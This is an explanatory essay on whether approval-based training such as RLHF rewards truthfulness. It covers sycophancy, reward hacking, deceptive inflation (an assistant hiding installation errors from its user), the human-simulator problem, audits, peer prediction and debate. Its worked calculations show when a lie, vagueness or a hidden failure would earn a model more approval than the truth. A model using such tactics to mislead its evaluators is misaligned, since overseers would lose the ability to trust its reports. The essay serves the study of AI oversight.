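# Whether truthful answers are the cheapest route to human approval

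## The question and the arguments on each side

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to write by predicting text. Their developers then train them to give answers that people want. Much of this later training depends on the approval of a judge, usually a person but sometimes another AI model, who rates answers, picks the better one or votes. A judge can approve of a false answer, so researchers disagree about how such training affects truthfulness. Some argue that it rewards convincing answers over true ones. Others argue that telling the truth is still the easiest way to win approval, so a model that learns to please will mostly learn to be accurate.

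### How approval becomes a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A worker reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, so the worker does not have to give consistent marks on an absolute scale. Human verdicts are slow and expensive, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons of the updated model's answers.

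The usual mathematics of the comparison step gives every answer a value G and assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and β measures how closely choices follow the difference in value. With enough comparisons, one can infer the differences in value from the choices, and training needs only these differences. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what this procedure recovers when the judge sees only part of what the model did. The judge then chooses by the value they expect given what they can see, and the reward model learns that expected value instead of the real one.

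Companies still gather such comparisons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, workers from data platforms help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Companies also use approval from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, for which the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI also tests candidate models on small groups of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage. These trials don't train the models, but they still favor approval because the candidate that users like gets released. Some expert testers felt that the updated GPT-4o's behavior was slightly off, but the trial users liked it and OpenAI released it.

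Approval is never the whole reward. OpenAI also rewards correctness and safety, and developers can score some tasks automatically, such as playing a game or writing a program that has to run. The dispute is about the part of the reward that depends on someone's opinion of the answer.

### The argument that approval rewards convincing errors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument with an analogy in a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes* in September 2021. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials the child can think up. Some candidates are "saints", who want to help. Others are "sycophants", who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or "schemers", who want the job for their own purposes. All of them can do well on the child's tests.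 Humans evaluating a very capable model are in the child's position, and a sycophant model pursues their approval for its own sake. For example, if a financial adviser model earns approval when its customers seem to be making money, it may learn to put their money into Ponzi schemes.

Ten months later Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, applied the reasoning to an imaginary model, Alex, which a company trains on human feedback across many kinds of task. Where the evaluators hold a false belief and Alex knows better, an honest answer predictably earns less reward than the answer they expect. Had the Catholic Church trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have done better to keep quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise predicts reward hacking in future systems that developers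 fine-tune with RLHF, meaning that a model raises its measured reward while the intended quality stalls or falls. These works go on to much larger dangers, including AI systems that seize power. That conclusion needs further assumptions about goals and planning. The claim about truthfulness needs only these steps:

1. In approval training, reward follows what the judge believes about an answer and not whether the answer is true.
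2. Judges miss some errors.
3. Training finds whatever behaviour earns reward.
4. So training reinforces the errors that convince judges.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, but Lang and colleagues identify an exception. A judge who knew exactly how the model behaves in general and who reasoned perfectly would be right on average about its performance even without seeing it, though no real judge meets both conditions.

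Premise 2 has to be stronger than it looks. The argument works only if judges' mistakes lean in a predictable direction, for instance towards answers that agree with the judge or sound expert. If the mistakes were purely random, true answers would still score higher on average. Cotra does assume systematic mistakes, and sycophancy (telling people what they believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy) is the obvious way to exploit them.

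Premise 3 depends on how thoroughly training searches, since a weak process might never find the errors that would be rewarded. Cotra thinks it "dangerous and brittle" to rely on this, because training would have to be strong enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to find a strategy that is reliably rewarded more than honesty.

The conclusion has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that approval training reinforces some convincing errors, which follows almost immediately from the premises. The stronger version is that approval training makes a model better at seeming right without making it right more often, or even makes it less truthful overall. The premises alone do not establish this, because the same training also rewards every true answer that judges recognise as true. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger version experimentally in *Language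 Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

### Three replies

One reply is that the truth is the easiest answer to defend once somebody checks some of the claims. A true answer already fits the other facts. A false one needs supporting falsehoods, and the speaker cannot tell in advance which of them the judge may check. If the penalty for exposure is far larger than the gain from a successful lie, a few checks are enough to discourage lying. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a photograph that the judge cannot see. One speaker truthfully says it shows a cat and points to its green eye. The other has claimed it shows a dog, so he must explain the green spot as a blade of grass, which implies more green just above or below it. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) builds a formal model on a similar idea. A judge with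 rough knowledge of the answer compares an informed chatbot with an uninformed one, and each aims only to be chosen. A true answer never contradicts what the judge knows, whereas an invented one avoids this only by luck. In the equilibrium that serves the judge best, the informed chatbot tells the truth. This requires the judge to settle ties in favour of the more extreme answer, because tossing a coin would again give the chatbot a reason to offer a safely moderate one.

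A bolder reply is that persuasiveness itself tracks truth once there is an opponent. It comes from work on debate, a training method proposed by Irving and colleagues in which two models argue before a judge and the winner receives the reward. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". On this view, persuasive skill helps an honest debater more than a dishonest one, because the honest debater can direct the judge to the evidence, while the dishonest one must draw the judge away from it as the opponent keeps bringing it up. Judges should therefore become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive, and developers could get truthful answers by selecting for persuasiveness, without knowing the right answers themselves. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) argues that if judges also vote automatically against any debater caught in a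 lie, the best debaters should never lie. Defenders of this reply appeal to experiments more than to theory, and Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, grant that earlier studies found debate can help judges who lack expertise or information. The reply depends on whether judges follow the better argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) allows that a compelling lie may beat the correct answer in some debates, and Irving and colleagues themselves worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear.

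The last reply is that a judge who misses an error on first reading may still discover it later, when the program crashes or the investment fails. People then withdraw their approval, stop using the product or complain, and the developer can replace the reward for that answer with a large penalty. This only requires that the consequences come while someone can still trace them to the answer. OpenAI's statement on the GPT-4o update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), is consistent with this argument. The company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and it began to withdraw the update within days. Cotra had foreseen such corrections in 2021 and doubted that they settle the matter. A sycophant model that meets late penalties might become honest, or might just get better at avoiding detection, and its developers could have trouble telling which.

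### What "cheapest" can mean

People who call truth the cheapest route to approval may mean different things by "cheapest". In the replies about checking and late discovery, it means having the lowest expected loss from being caught, which is the chance that somebody exposes the answer multiplied by the loss if that happens. True answers do well by this measure, though not perfectly, since a judge with a false belief will mark a true answer down, which was Alex's difficulty with the Church.

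"Cheapest" can also mean easiest to reach through training. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the model, moves in small steps towards higher reward and may reach one behaviour long before another. When two rules fit the training examples equally well, the examples don't determine which one the model learns. In an illustration from Cotra's 2021 post, a network trained only on red objects of a certain shape will probably learn to recognise the colour rather than the shape. Optimists expect honesty to be the easier rule to learn. They think a model rewarded for honest answers where people can check will also answer honestly where they cannot.

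Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why it is far from certain that truthful answers are the easiest route to human approval. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and answers questions about it. One version, the "direct translator", reports what the system has worked out about the room. Another, the "human simulator", gives the answer that a person watching the camera would give. The two earn the same score when the human labels are right, and it is an open question which of them training would produce. But when a labeller was fooled, the simulator copies the mistake and scores higher, so errors in the labels push training away from honesty, even if training favoured honesty at first.

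Truthful and untruthful answers can also differ in how much effort they take. A model that already holds the answer may need less computation to state it than to invent a consistent alternative, and Cotra mentions the idea of penalising long thinking for this reason. On a hard question, a plausible guess takes much less work than finding the answer. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the diamond problem, considers the possibility that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating what the system has worked out. Effort matters only if the developers penalise it, because a reward model that scores the finished text gives the same score however much work produced it.

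A made-up reference in an essay takes almost no effort to write, but a single search exposes it. Whether training removes the habit of making up references depends on whether the judges search for them.

### When the model knows and when it does not

Much confusion comes from treating two situations as one. In the first, the model knows the truth and could say it. "Knows" here means only that the model's computation contains the information. For example, a system that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must represent the tampering in some form. Lang and colleagues give a simple case in which an assistant installs software for a user, the installation fails, and the assistant can send the error message where the user will never see it. The truthful report, "the installation failed", is specific and available to the assistant, and the user can test it by trying to start the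 program, so all three replies can apply.

In the other situation the model lacks the answer, so the truthful reply is "I don't know". Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a village bridge was built, and the chatbot has learned nothing that settles the date. A confident "1887" looks more helpful than an admission of ignorance. A fact-check would find nothing to confirm in the admission, and it would count against the guess only if the date was wrong.

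Suppose an answer scores 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Suppose also that a guess is right one time in five, and that the judge accepts every right guess and half of the wrong ones. Guessing then scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 on average, so "I don't know" must score more than 0.6 to be the better policy. If the judge catches every error, guessing still averages 0.2, which is more than "I don't know" scores if it gets no credit. Better checking alone therefore never makes admitting ignorance the better policy. The scoring has to give credit for it or deduct marks for wrong answers.

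Irving and colleagues saw the problem and proposed that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without the second condition, a debater could win any question by pleading ignorance, and debate would be useless. It is also hard to verify that a model strikes the right balance, because developers would notice one that pleads ignorance constantly but might not notice one that does so too rarely.

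Hörner and Onuchic's model makes the same distinction. The same incentive leads the informed chatbot to tell the truth and the uninformed one to hallucinate, or fabricate an answer, because the model gives it no way to abstain. In the simplest version, the fabricated answers have the same overall spread as true ones. Under looser assumptions, they shift towards whatever the judge is likely to find plausible.

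## When partial checking makes a false answer cost more than a true one

The need for supporting falsehoods can make lying earn less approval than honesty, depending on how many false claims the answer contains, how often the judge checks, and how much approval an honest answer would have earned. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these quantities trade off.

### How many false claims it takes

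Suppose a false answer rests on k false claims. The judge checks each claim independently with probability q and withholds approval if any check finds a false claim. The answer survives with probability (1 − q)^k. A false answer that survives wins approval 0.9 of the time, since the speaker could make it as pleasing as possible. A true answer yields only 0.6 after subtracting the effort of finding it.

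If the judge checks one claim in ten, a lie with k false claims earns 0.9 × 0.9^k. That is 0.66 for three false claims, which is more than the truth earns, and 0.59 for four, which is less. So checking a tenth of the claims is enough to make the truth earn more when the lie contains four or more false claims.

The incentive to be truthful is weaker if the model does not know the answer, because then it cannot earn the 0.6. Suppose "I don't know" earns 0.2. A bluff earns more than that unless it contains at least fifteen false claims. Few short answers contain that many, and the made-up date for the village bridge is only one. The calculation also leaves out lucky guesses, which would favour bluffing further.

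An answer with nothing checkable in it has k = 0. It earns 0.9 however often the judge checks, so it never loses.

In general, a lie stops paying once k is larger than ln(h/0.9) ÷ ln(1 − q), where h is what the honest answer earns. The thresholds move quickly with the rate of checking:

| Chance that the judge checks a claim | False claims at which a true answer earns more | False claims at which "I don't know" earns more |
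|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | 150 |
| 5% | 8 | 30 |
| 10% | 4 | 15 |
| 20% | 2 | 7 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 |

The checking rate needed to make a false claim worse than the truth depends heavily on the gap between 0.9 and 0.6. If the truth netted 0.85, a checking rate of 10% would be enough to make a single false claim net less. Ordinary approval training penalizes effort little or not at all, so in practice a gap this wide would come mostly from judges who dislike the true answer, as the Church would have disliked Alex's astronomy.

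The argument about supporting falsehoods also assumes that the judge checks each claim independently. Some judges look up everything in one answer out of ten and nothing in the other nine. With such a judge, a false answer goes undetected 90% of the time whether it contains one false claim or fifty, so the argument does not apply.

A bigger problem for the reply is that the speaker can choose k. At a checking rate of 10%, a lie that depends on one false claim among twenty true ones earns 0.81, comfortably more than the truth. Training that searches widely will find the lies that earn more than the truth, which are those that depend on very few false claims, though most lies a model could tell may well earn less.

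A check can also wrongly refute a true claim. If one check in ten does this, a true answer with forty checkable claims passes only 67% of the time. An honest model would then have a reason to be vague too.

### What penalties add, and who does the checking

Suppose being caught carries a penalty L as well as losing the approval. A lie with one false claim then earns 0.81 − 0.1L, which is less than the truth earns if L is above 2.1, and less than "I don't know" earns if L is above 6.1. A large enough penalty can therefore make up for the missing claims, except at k = 0, where there is nothing to catch.

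Economists have long applied this calculation to crime. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trace it to a 1968 article by Gary Becker, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo used similar reasoning to analyse tax evasion in 1972.

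A more recent model fits the case of the ignorant chatbot well. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study claims for benefits, credit and tax relief, where an agency pays people according to what they report and audits some of the reports. A lie is worth the payment it brings minus the audit probability times the penalty. A given lie is worth the same to every applicant, but honest reports pay different amounts. Applicants therefore misreport if their honest report would pay less than the best lie is worth, and tell the truth if it would pay more.

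In one example, an honest low report pays 1, a high report pays 2, and the penalty for a false high report is 4. Lying earns 2 − 4p on average, where p is the audit probability, so the agency has to audit more than a quarter of the high reports to make honesty pay better. If the low report paid almost nothing, the agency would have to audit about half. A chatbot whose honest answer is "I don't know" resembles the applicant with the low report. Rewarding that admission more reduces the checking needed to discourage false answers.

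Das and colleagues also prove that a larger penalty can never hurt an agency that commits to its audit policy in advance. The conclusion changes if the auditor is a model that learns from rewards. In the game that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, a "solver" answers and an "auditor" decides whether to check. The solver gets an extra benefit from a persuasive wrong answer. To deter such answers, the audit rate must exceed this benefit divided by the difference in reward between an answer that passes an audit and one that fails. If the benefit is 0.3 and the difference is 1, the auditor must check more than 30% of answers. If a larger penalty raises the difference to 3, the threshold falls to 10%.

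But the auditor earns a reward only for catching errors, pays a cost for each audit and loses something for wrongly flagging a good answer. Once the solver is nearly always honest, auditing is a losing business and the auditor stops, which makes lying attractive again. The two balance where the share of honest answers equals

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + charge for a wrong flag).

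The solver's penalty does not appear in this formula. With a reward of 1, a cost of 0.1 and a charge of 0.2, the solver is honest 75% of the time. Tripling the reward difference cuts audits to a third but does not change how often the solver is honest. Agarwal and colleagues add that training may not settle at this balance, and they propose continually adjusting both models' rewards instead of looking for one fixed set.

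The researchers tested this on programming tasks with copies of a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or abstained, the auditor wrote a test meant to break the program or let it pass, and the benchmark's own tests determined whether the program was correct. With adjustable rewards, the share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, it stayed at about 60%. On another benchmark, the share was 57% with adjustable rewards and 84% with a fixed right-or-wrong reward, but the solver with adjustable rewards abstained much more often and solved fewer tasks. When the researchers trained a solver alone and rewarded it for abstaining, it abstained on almost everything.

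Each method had only one training run, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The result still suggests that giving credit for "I don't know" works on real models, and that developers can easily give too much.

### One check and no penalty

Many judges can only say yes or no and cannot impose a penalty. A speaker with a bad case then loses nothing by lying, because an honest confession would also get a no. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out the best a listener can do without penalties. The speaker knows two facts and wants a yes whatever those facts are, but the listener can check only one. For example, a job applicant describes their work for two previous employers, and the manager has time to interview only one of those employers.

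Suppose the manager wants to hire only people who did well in both jobs. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that under any rule, the manager's probabilities of error add up to at least 1 across three applicants: one who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first and one who did well only in the second. They call this the L-principle. If the manager hires after hearing praise from the first employer, the applicant who did well only there could get the job by telling the same story as the qualified applicant. The same goes for the second employer. If the manager rejects the story without calling anyone, the qualified applicant is rejected too.

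The best rule depends on the problem. Suppose performance in each of two jobs is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the manager wants a total of at least 1. If the manager always calls the same employer and ignores what the applicant says, the manager decides wrongly a quarter of the time. Asking for both numbers and checking one at random is no better. But if the manager asks the applicant to point to one job with a score of at least two thirds, and checks that one, the manager decides wrongly only a sixth of the time.

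Random checks lead to fewer errors than fixed rules when a single fact is uninformative by itself. In another example, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. If there are five possible testimonies and all pairs are equally likely, a random check errs in 10% of cases and the best fixed rule errs in 16%. With two facts and one check, the best rule never errs in more than a third of cases.

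The listener reaches these fairly good decisions by choosing which evidence to demand, not by making the truth easier to tell. Speakers with a weak case still claim a strong one. A judge who gives zero both to "I don't know" and to an exposed error is in the same position as this listener.

### Qualities that nobody measures

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) go further and argue that incomplete evaluation always distorts behaviour. The model divides limited effort among several qualities the developer cares about, such as accuracy and clarity, but the evaluation measures only some of them. The model's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the developer's real aims, so it has two incentives to improve a measured quality but only one to improve an unmeasured quality. They prove that the model puts no more effort into an unmeasured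 quality than the developer would want, and normally less.

Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, but the evaluation measures only one. If the model's behaviour follows the evaluation and the developer's real aims equally, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it, the model puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality and 20% into the other. The developer would want an even split.

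Measuring a quality does not help much if the evaluation weights it badly. Wang and Huang attribute sycophancy to bad weighting. When raters cannot tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the resulting reward model gives satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and training then makes the model's answers too pleasing.

They expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, because tools can go wrong individually or in pairs. If every pair matters, ten tools give 55 things to evaluate and a hundred give 5,050. A developer who builds five evaluations per tool covers 91% of these with ten tools but 10% with a hundred.

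Their proof assumes a fixed set of qualities that never affect the reward. But if a judge picks claims at random, every checkable claim has some chance of affecting the verdict, even if the judge checks only two or three in each answer. This is why, in the k-claims calculation, a checking rate of 10% can protect an answer even when the judge never sees most of its claims. So a limited number of checks does not refute the reply about checking. The reply does not cover claims that no check can reach, and more tools probably mean more of those.

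### When the model controls what the judge sees

The calculation also assumed that the speaker can't influence q, but an AI agent working on someone's computer often can. Lang and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the hidden installation error, prove a general result about this influence.

Every policy, meaning a rule for how the model behaves, has a real average value and an apparent one, which is the average value a judge would assign from what they can see. The apparent value minus the real value equals the judge's average overestimation minus their average underestimation. Training on the judge's preferences raises the apparent value. If the policy with the highest apparent value and the policy with the highest real value differ on both measures, the judge must overestimate the first policy more than the second, underestimate it less, or both.

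Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and the assistant succeeds 70% of the time. A user who sees a clean log thinks the installation is 90% likely to have worked, and a user who sees an error knows it failed. If the assistant shows its errors, its average apparent value is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If it hides them, every log looks clean and its apparent value is 0.9. The real average value is 0.7 in both cases. Hiding the errors raises the average overestimation from 0 to 0.27 and leaves the average underestimation at 0.07.

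Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for a policy that earns more because the judge overestimates it more. A model can also go too far in reducing underestimation. They call it "overjustification" when a policy gives up real value to make its good work more visible, like a child who vacuums only the rooms where their parents are sitting, which proves that the child is working but annoys everybody.

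When answers are either right or wrong and the judge is always sure of the verdict, average overestimation is the share of false positives, which are wrong answers that the judge accepts.

The clean log contains no false statement, so reading it more carefully would not reveal the failure. The assistant has in effect turned its failure into an answer with k = 0. Starting the program would expose the failure at once, because that tests the installation itself. The theorem describes the best policy under a reward model learned from unlimited data, assuming the judge's way of forming beliefs stays fixed. It does not show how far real training moves toward that policy. Lang and colleagues also discuss correcting the reward with a model of how the judge forms beliefs from what they see. In some cases, this would remove the advantage of hiding errors, if developers could describe human beliefs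 accurately enough.

### Reporting what the model knows or predicting what the judge believes

The discussion so far compares the rewards for different answers, but training may also find one rule for producing answers more easily than another. In the diamond problem from the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the two candidate rules are the direct translator, which reports the system's latent knowledge, and the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

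The translator seems at first to be simpler than the simulator, because the system has already worked out where the diamond is and the simulator also needs a model of a human. If the system happens to represent the room in terms of diamonds, doors and thieves, the translator may need only a short rule that finds the part representing the diamond's position and puts it into words.

But the system may not represent the room that way. It may predict the camera's images from quantities that have no names in any human language, so the translator needs a long dictionary to convert them into human concepts. This dictionary can keep growing as the system becomes more sophisticated, while the simulated human gets no more complicated. Past some point, simulating the human is the shorter rule. A language model has also already learned a great deal about what people believe from predicting their writing,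 which makes the human easier to simulate.

Neither rule is simpler in every case. Honest reporting is probably simpler when the system's concepts are close to human ones, and loses that advantage as the concepts become less similar. This is worrying because people most need honest reports when they understand the system poorly.

Developers could ask many related questions and penalise contradictions, but these consistency checks would not catch every false answer. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and put a photograph in front of the camera. The developers ask whether the diamond is there, whether anyone opened the door and whether the pedestal still carries a weight. A careless simulator might contradict itself, but one that simulates a single coherent observer will not. The observer believes the diamond is there, and so believes that nobody opened the door and that the pedestal carries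 a weight. All three answers are false or unsupported, but the check does not penalise them because they are consistent with one another.

Consistency checks therefore penalize sloppy simulation but barely affect coherent simulation. They can even penalize the translator, if the truth is strange enough to seem inconsistent to the people who design the questions. Weighing the pedestal, by contrast, checks one of the claims against the room itself, and the simulator then gets it wrong unless its imagined observer can also see the scale.

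### Checking models against one another

Peer prediction is an attempt to reward honesty when nobody can check the facts. Economists developed it for surveys and crowdsourcing, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question. For each pair, one answer serves as the source and the other as the target. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then after reading it. The source earns

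log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the expert's estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the source gains log 2, or about 0.69. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the source loses the same amount. The expert only has to estimate how likely one text is after another, not decide who is right, and it is scored separately for assigning high probabilities to what the target wrote. Every participant serves as both source and target without knowing which role they are in, so they can't tell when it would be safe to be careless.

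A small example shows why honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. Suppose everyone, including the expert, knows that a question has two equally likely answers and that two honest participants agree 80% of the time. An honest source raises the expert's probability for the matching answer from 0.5 to 0.8 and scores 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19, on average. A source that reports the opposite of what it believes misleads the expert 80% of the time and averages −0.64. A source whose answer is unrelated to its belief scores zero if the expert recognises the answer as uninformative. With any number of possible answers, a source cannot improve the expert's prediction by misreporting what it knows, as long as the expert interprets reports correctly.

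The argument works only if all the participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on how likely each combination of honest answers is. Without this agreement, a source may do better by saying what the expert will find informative than by giving its own answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that large and varied groups of participants and experts can make up for the disagreement, because a lie that suits one expert's peculiar beliefs will not suit most others. Their theorem assumes that all the priors come from the same population and differ only by a bounded amount.

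The groups may have to be very large. With fairly modest disagreement (a value of 1 for the combined bound in the theorem), four possible answers, a gain from lying of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a minimum of about 720 participants and 720 experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem does not explain its success, though that success is still evidence that the method can work.

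In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used peer prediction to score answers from four copies of the model, one of which was told to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM, which has 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the Llama model. From the scores they built 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers and trained the damaged model to prefer the better ones. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards. The training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

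Weak experts were often better at spotting deception than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can mostly predict the target's answer without help, while a weak one has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms its predictions more visibly. Ordinary model judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The pattern also held for a model trained by Wen and colleagues, which had learned to mislead through RLHF.

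Peer prediction did not reward truth consistently. In mathematics and biology, more accurate models had higher average peer prediction scores (correlations of 0.80 and 0.82), but the correlation was almost zero in the humanities (0.02) and negative in general knowledge (−0.56). For individual answers, the link between score and correctness was weak. It was strongest with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert (0.19) and became negative with experts of 3 and 7 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24 by rating the answers directly.

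The outcome also depends on how many participants deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, a lone deceiver lost, but two or three deceivers won. With a much smaller expert, honesty mostly won even against two or three. The theory allows for this kind of failure because, although no other equilibrium gives a higher reward than the honest one, participants who all lie according to the same code can predict one another just as well. The theorem also covers only a participant who deceives alone, not groups that cooperate.

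In the theorem, "honest" means that a model reports its own answer, whether or not it is correct. If the other participants have all learned the same popular misconception, repeating it predicts their answers very well, and a model with the correct answer may score lower for reporting it. Peer prediction can elicit models' own answers without anyone checking the facts, so it cannot correct an error they share.

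### What the checks have to be like

In the k-claims calculation, the speaker knows how often the judge checks claims but not which ones. If it could tell in advance which claims would be checked, it would tell the truth in those and lie in the rest, and forty false claims would carry no more risk of being caught than one. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden examine this problem in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026). According to *Blindfold* (2026), they find that random oversight deters an agent that maximises its own reward only if the agent cannot learn of the check before it acts.

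*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* explores hiding from an AI system whether a task is real or part of a test. The uncertainty could lead a badly behaved system to reveal itself during a test, or to behave well during real work. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), frequent audits reduce the gains from exploiting a reward model.

A model's answer can determine whether it gets checked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked models which parts of a question had influenced their answers, and tested the reports by changing those parts to see whether the answer changed. An auditor who can run only a few tests might reasonably test the parts the model calls important. A report that nothing was important then goes untested and loses no points, while a truthful report that names an important part loses some because the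 tests are noisy. If changing a part changes the answer half the time and the auditor tries three changes, the truthful report loses 0.083 on average.

Rewarding a model for each part it reports creates the opposite problem, because the model can then gain by naming parts that had no influence. Choosing what to test without regard to the report solves the problem, and doing so for a small share of the tests is enough to make a truthful report score higher than saying nothing mattered. When the researchers explained the scoring, five commercial models switched almost perfectly between silence and truthful reports as the rule changed. A judge who checks only the boldest claims in an answer faces the same problem, since a model can escape those checks by being vague.

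Because answers can be vague, the judge also has to consider whether they can be checked. In the k-claims calculation, an answer with nothing to check loses to the truth only if its initial approval rate is below 0.6, and to "I don't know" only if that rate is below 0.2. A judge can push the rate below these thresholds by marking down answers that give no dates, sources or testable predictions. This also penalizes some good answers, because useful advice about a difficult conversation may contain nothing anybody could look up. Sometimes a judge who could not check an answer alone can do so after an opponent points out the weak claim or a consequence appears later.

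Finally, a check has to compare the claim with something other than the judge's sense of what is likely. A search exposes a made-up reference, whereas asking whether its title sounds right mostly tests how well the model imitates titles. Suppose the second kind of check catches one false claim in ten. Applying it to 10% of the claims deters lying no more than a real check of 1%, so by the table above, a false answer must contain 41 false claims before a true one does better. True claims that sound odd will also fail such checks, which lowers the reward for true answers and raises the threshold further. More checking therefore helps the honest answer when the judge can run the program or look up the reference, but mainly increases the reward for sounding right when the judge can only ask whether a claim sounds right.

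## What debate theory proves about honest and dishonest debaters

If a lie rests on one false claim among twenty, a judge who checks claims at random will often miss it, but an opponent who knows which claim is false can point to it. For this reason, Irving and colleagues conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question, but also prove a theorem about ideal debaters. Later work tries to get similar guarantees for debaters with limited computing power.

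In this debate game, neither debater has to defend a false answer, and both may give the same answer. A debater can win by exposing a single flaw, even if the opponent's other points stand.

### How an opponent narrows down a false answer

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 64. The correct answer is 18, but Alice says 19. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to give separate counts for the two halves of the range. The counts must add up to 19, so at least one of them is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice has to split that range in the same way.

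| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for its two halves | True counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 |
| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| 49–64 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 57–64 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 57–60 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 57–58 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

After six splits, Alice is committed to the claim that 57 is prime. The judge finds that 57 is 3 × 19, so Bob wins. The judge only had to do some addition and test one number. A range of a billion numbers would take thirty splits. If Alice had said 18 and split it correctly, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

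### What a judge can settle with two ideal debaters

The theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle only questions it can solve in that time. If one adviser proposes solutions, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as a very large sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any question that a computer could answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer took. This class of questions, called PSPACE, includes counting the primes in an enormous range and finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

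Debate can answer any question in PSPACE because every such question can be written as a game between two debaters, Alice and Bob. The answer is yes exactly when Alice can get the judge to accept her case whatever Bob replies to each of her statements. One debate follows a single path through the possible arguments, but if both players are perfect, the result is the same as if the judge had examined every path.

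Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real models to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power. It also describes perfect play, which training may not reach. For example, Irving and colleagues worry that two debaters might both become honest, forget how to expose lies because they get no practice, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

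The assumption of unlimited computing power matters most. Bob could point to the false count because anyone can count the primes up to 64. If the range ran to numbers hundreds of digits long, he might know that Alice's total was wrong but be unable to tell which half contained the error.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020) report in *Debate update* that when they tried debate with people, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

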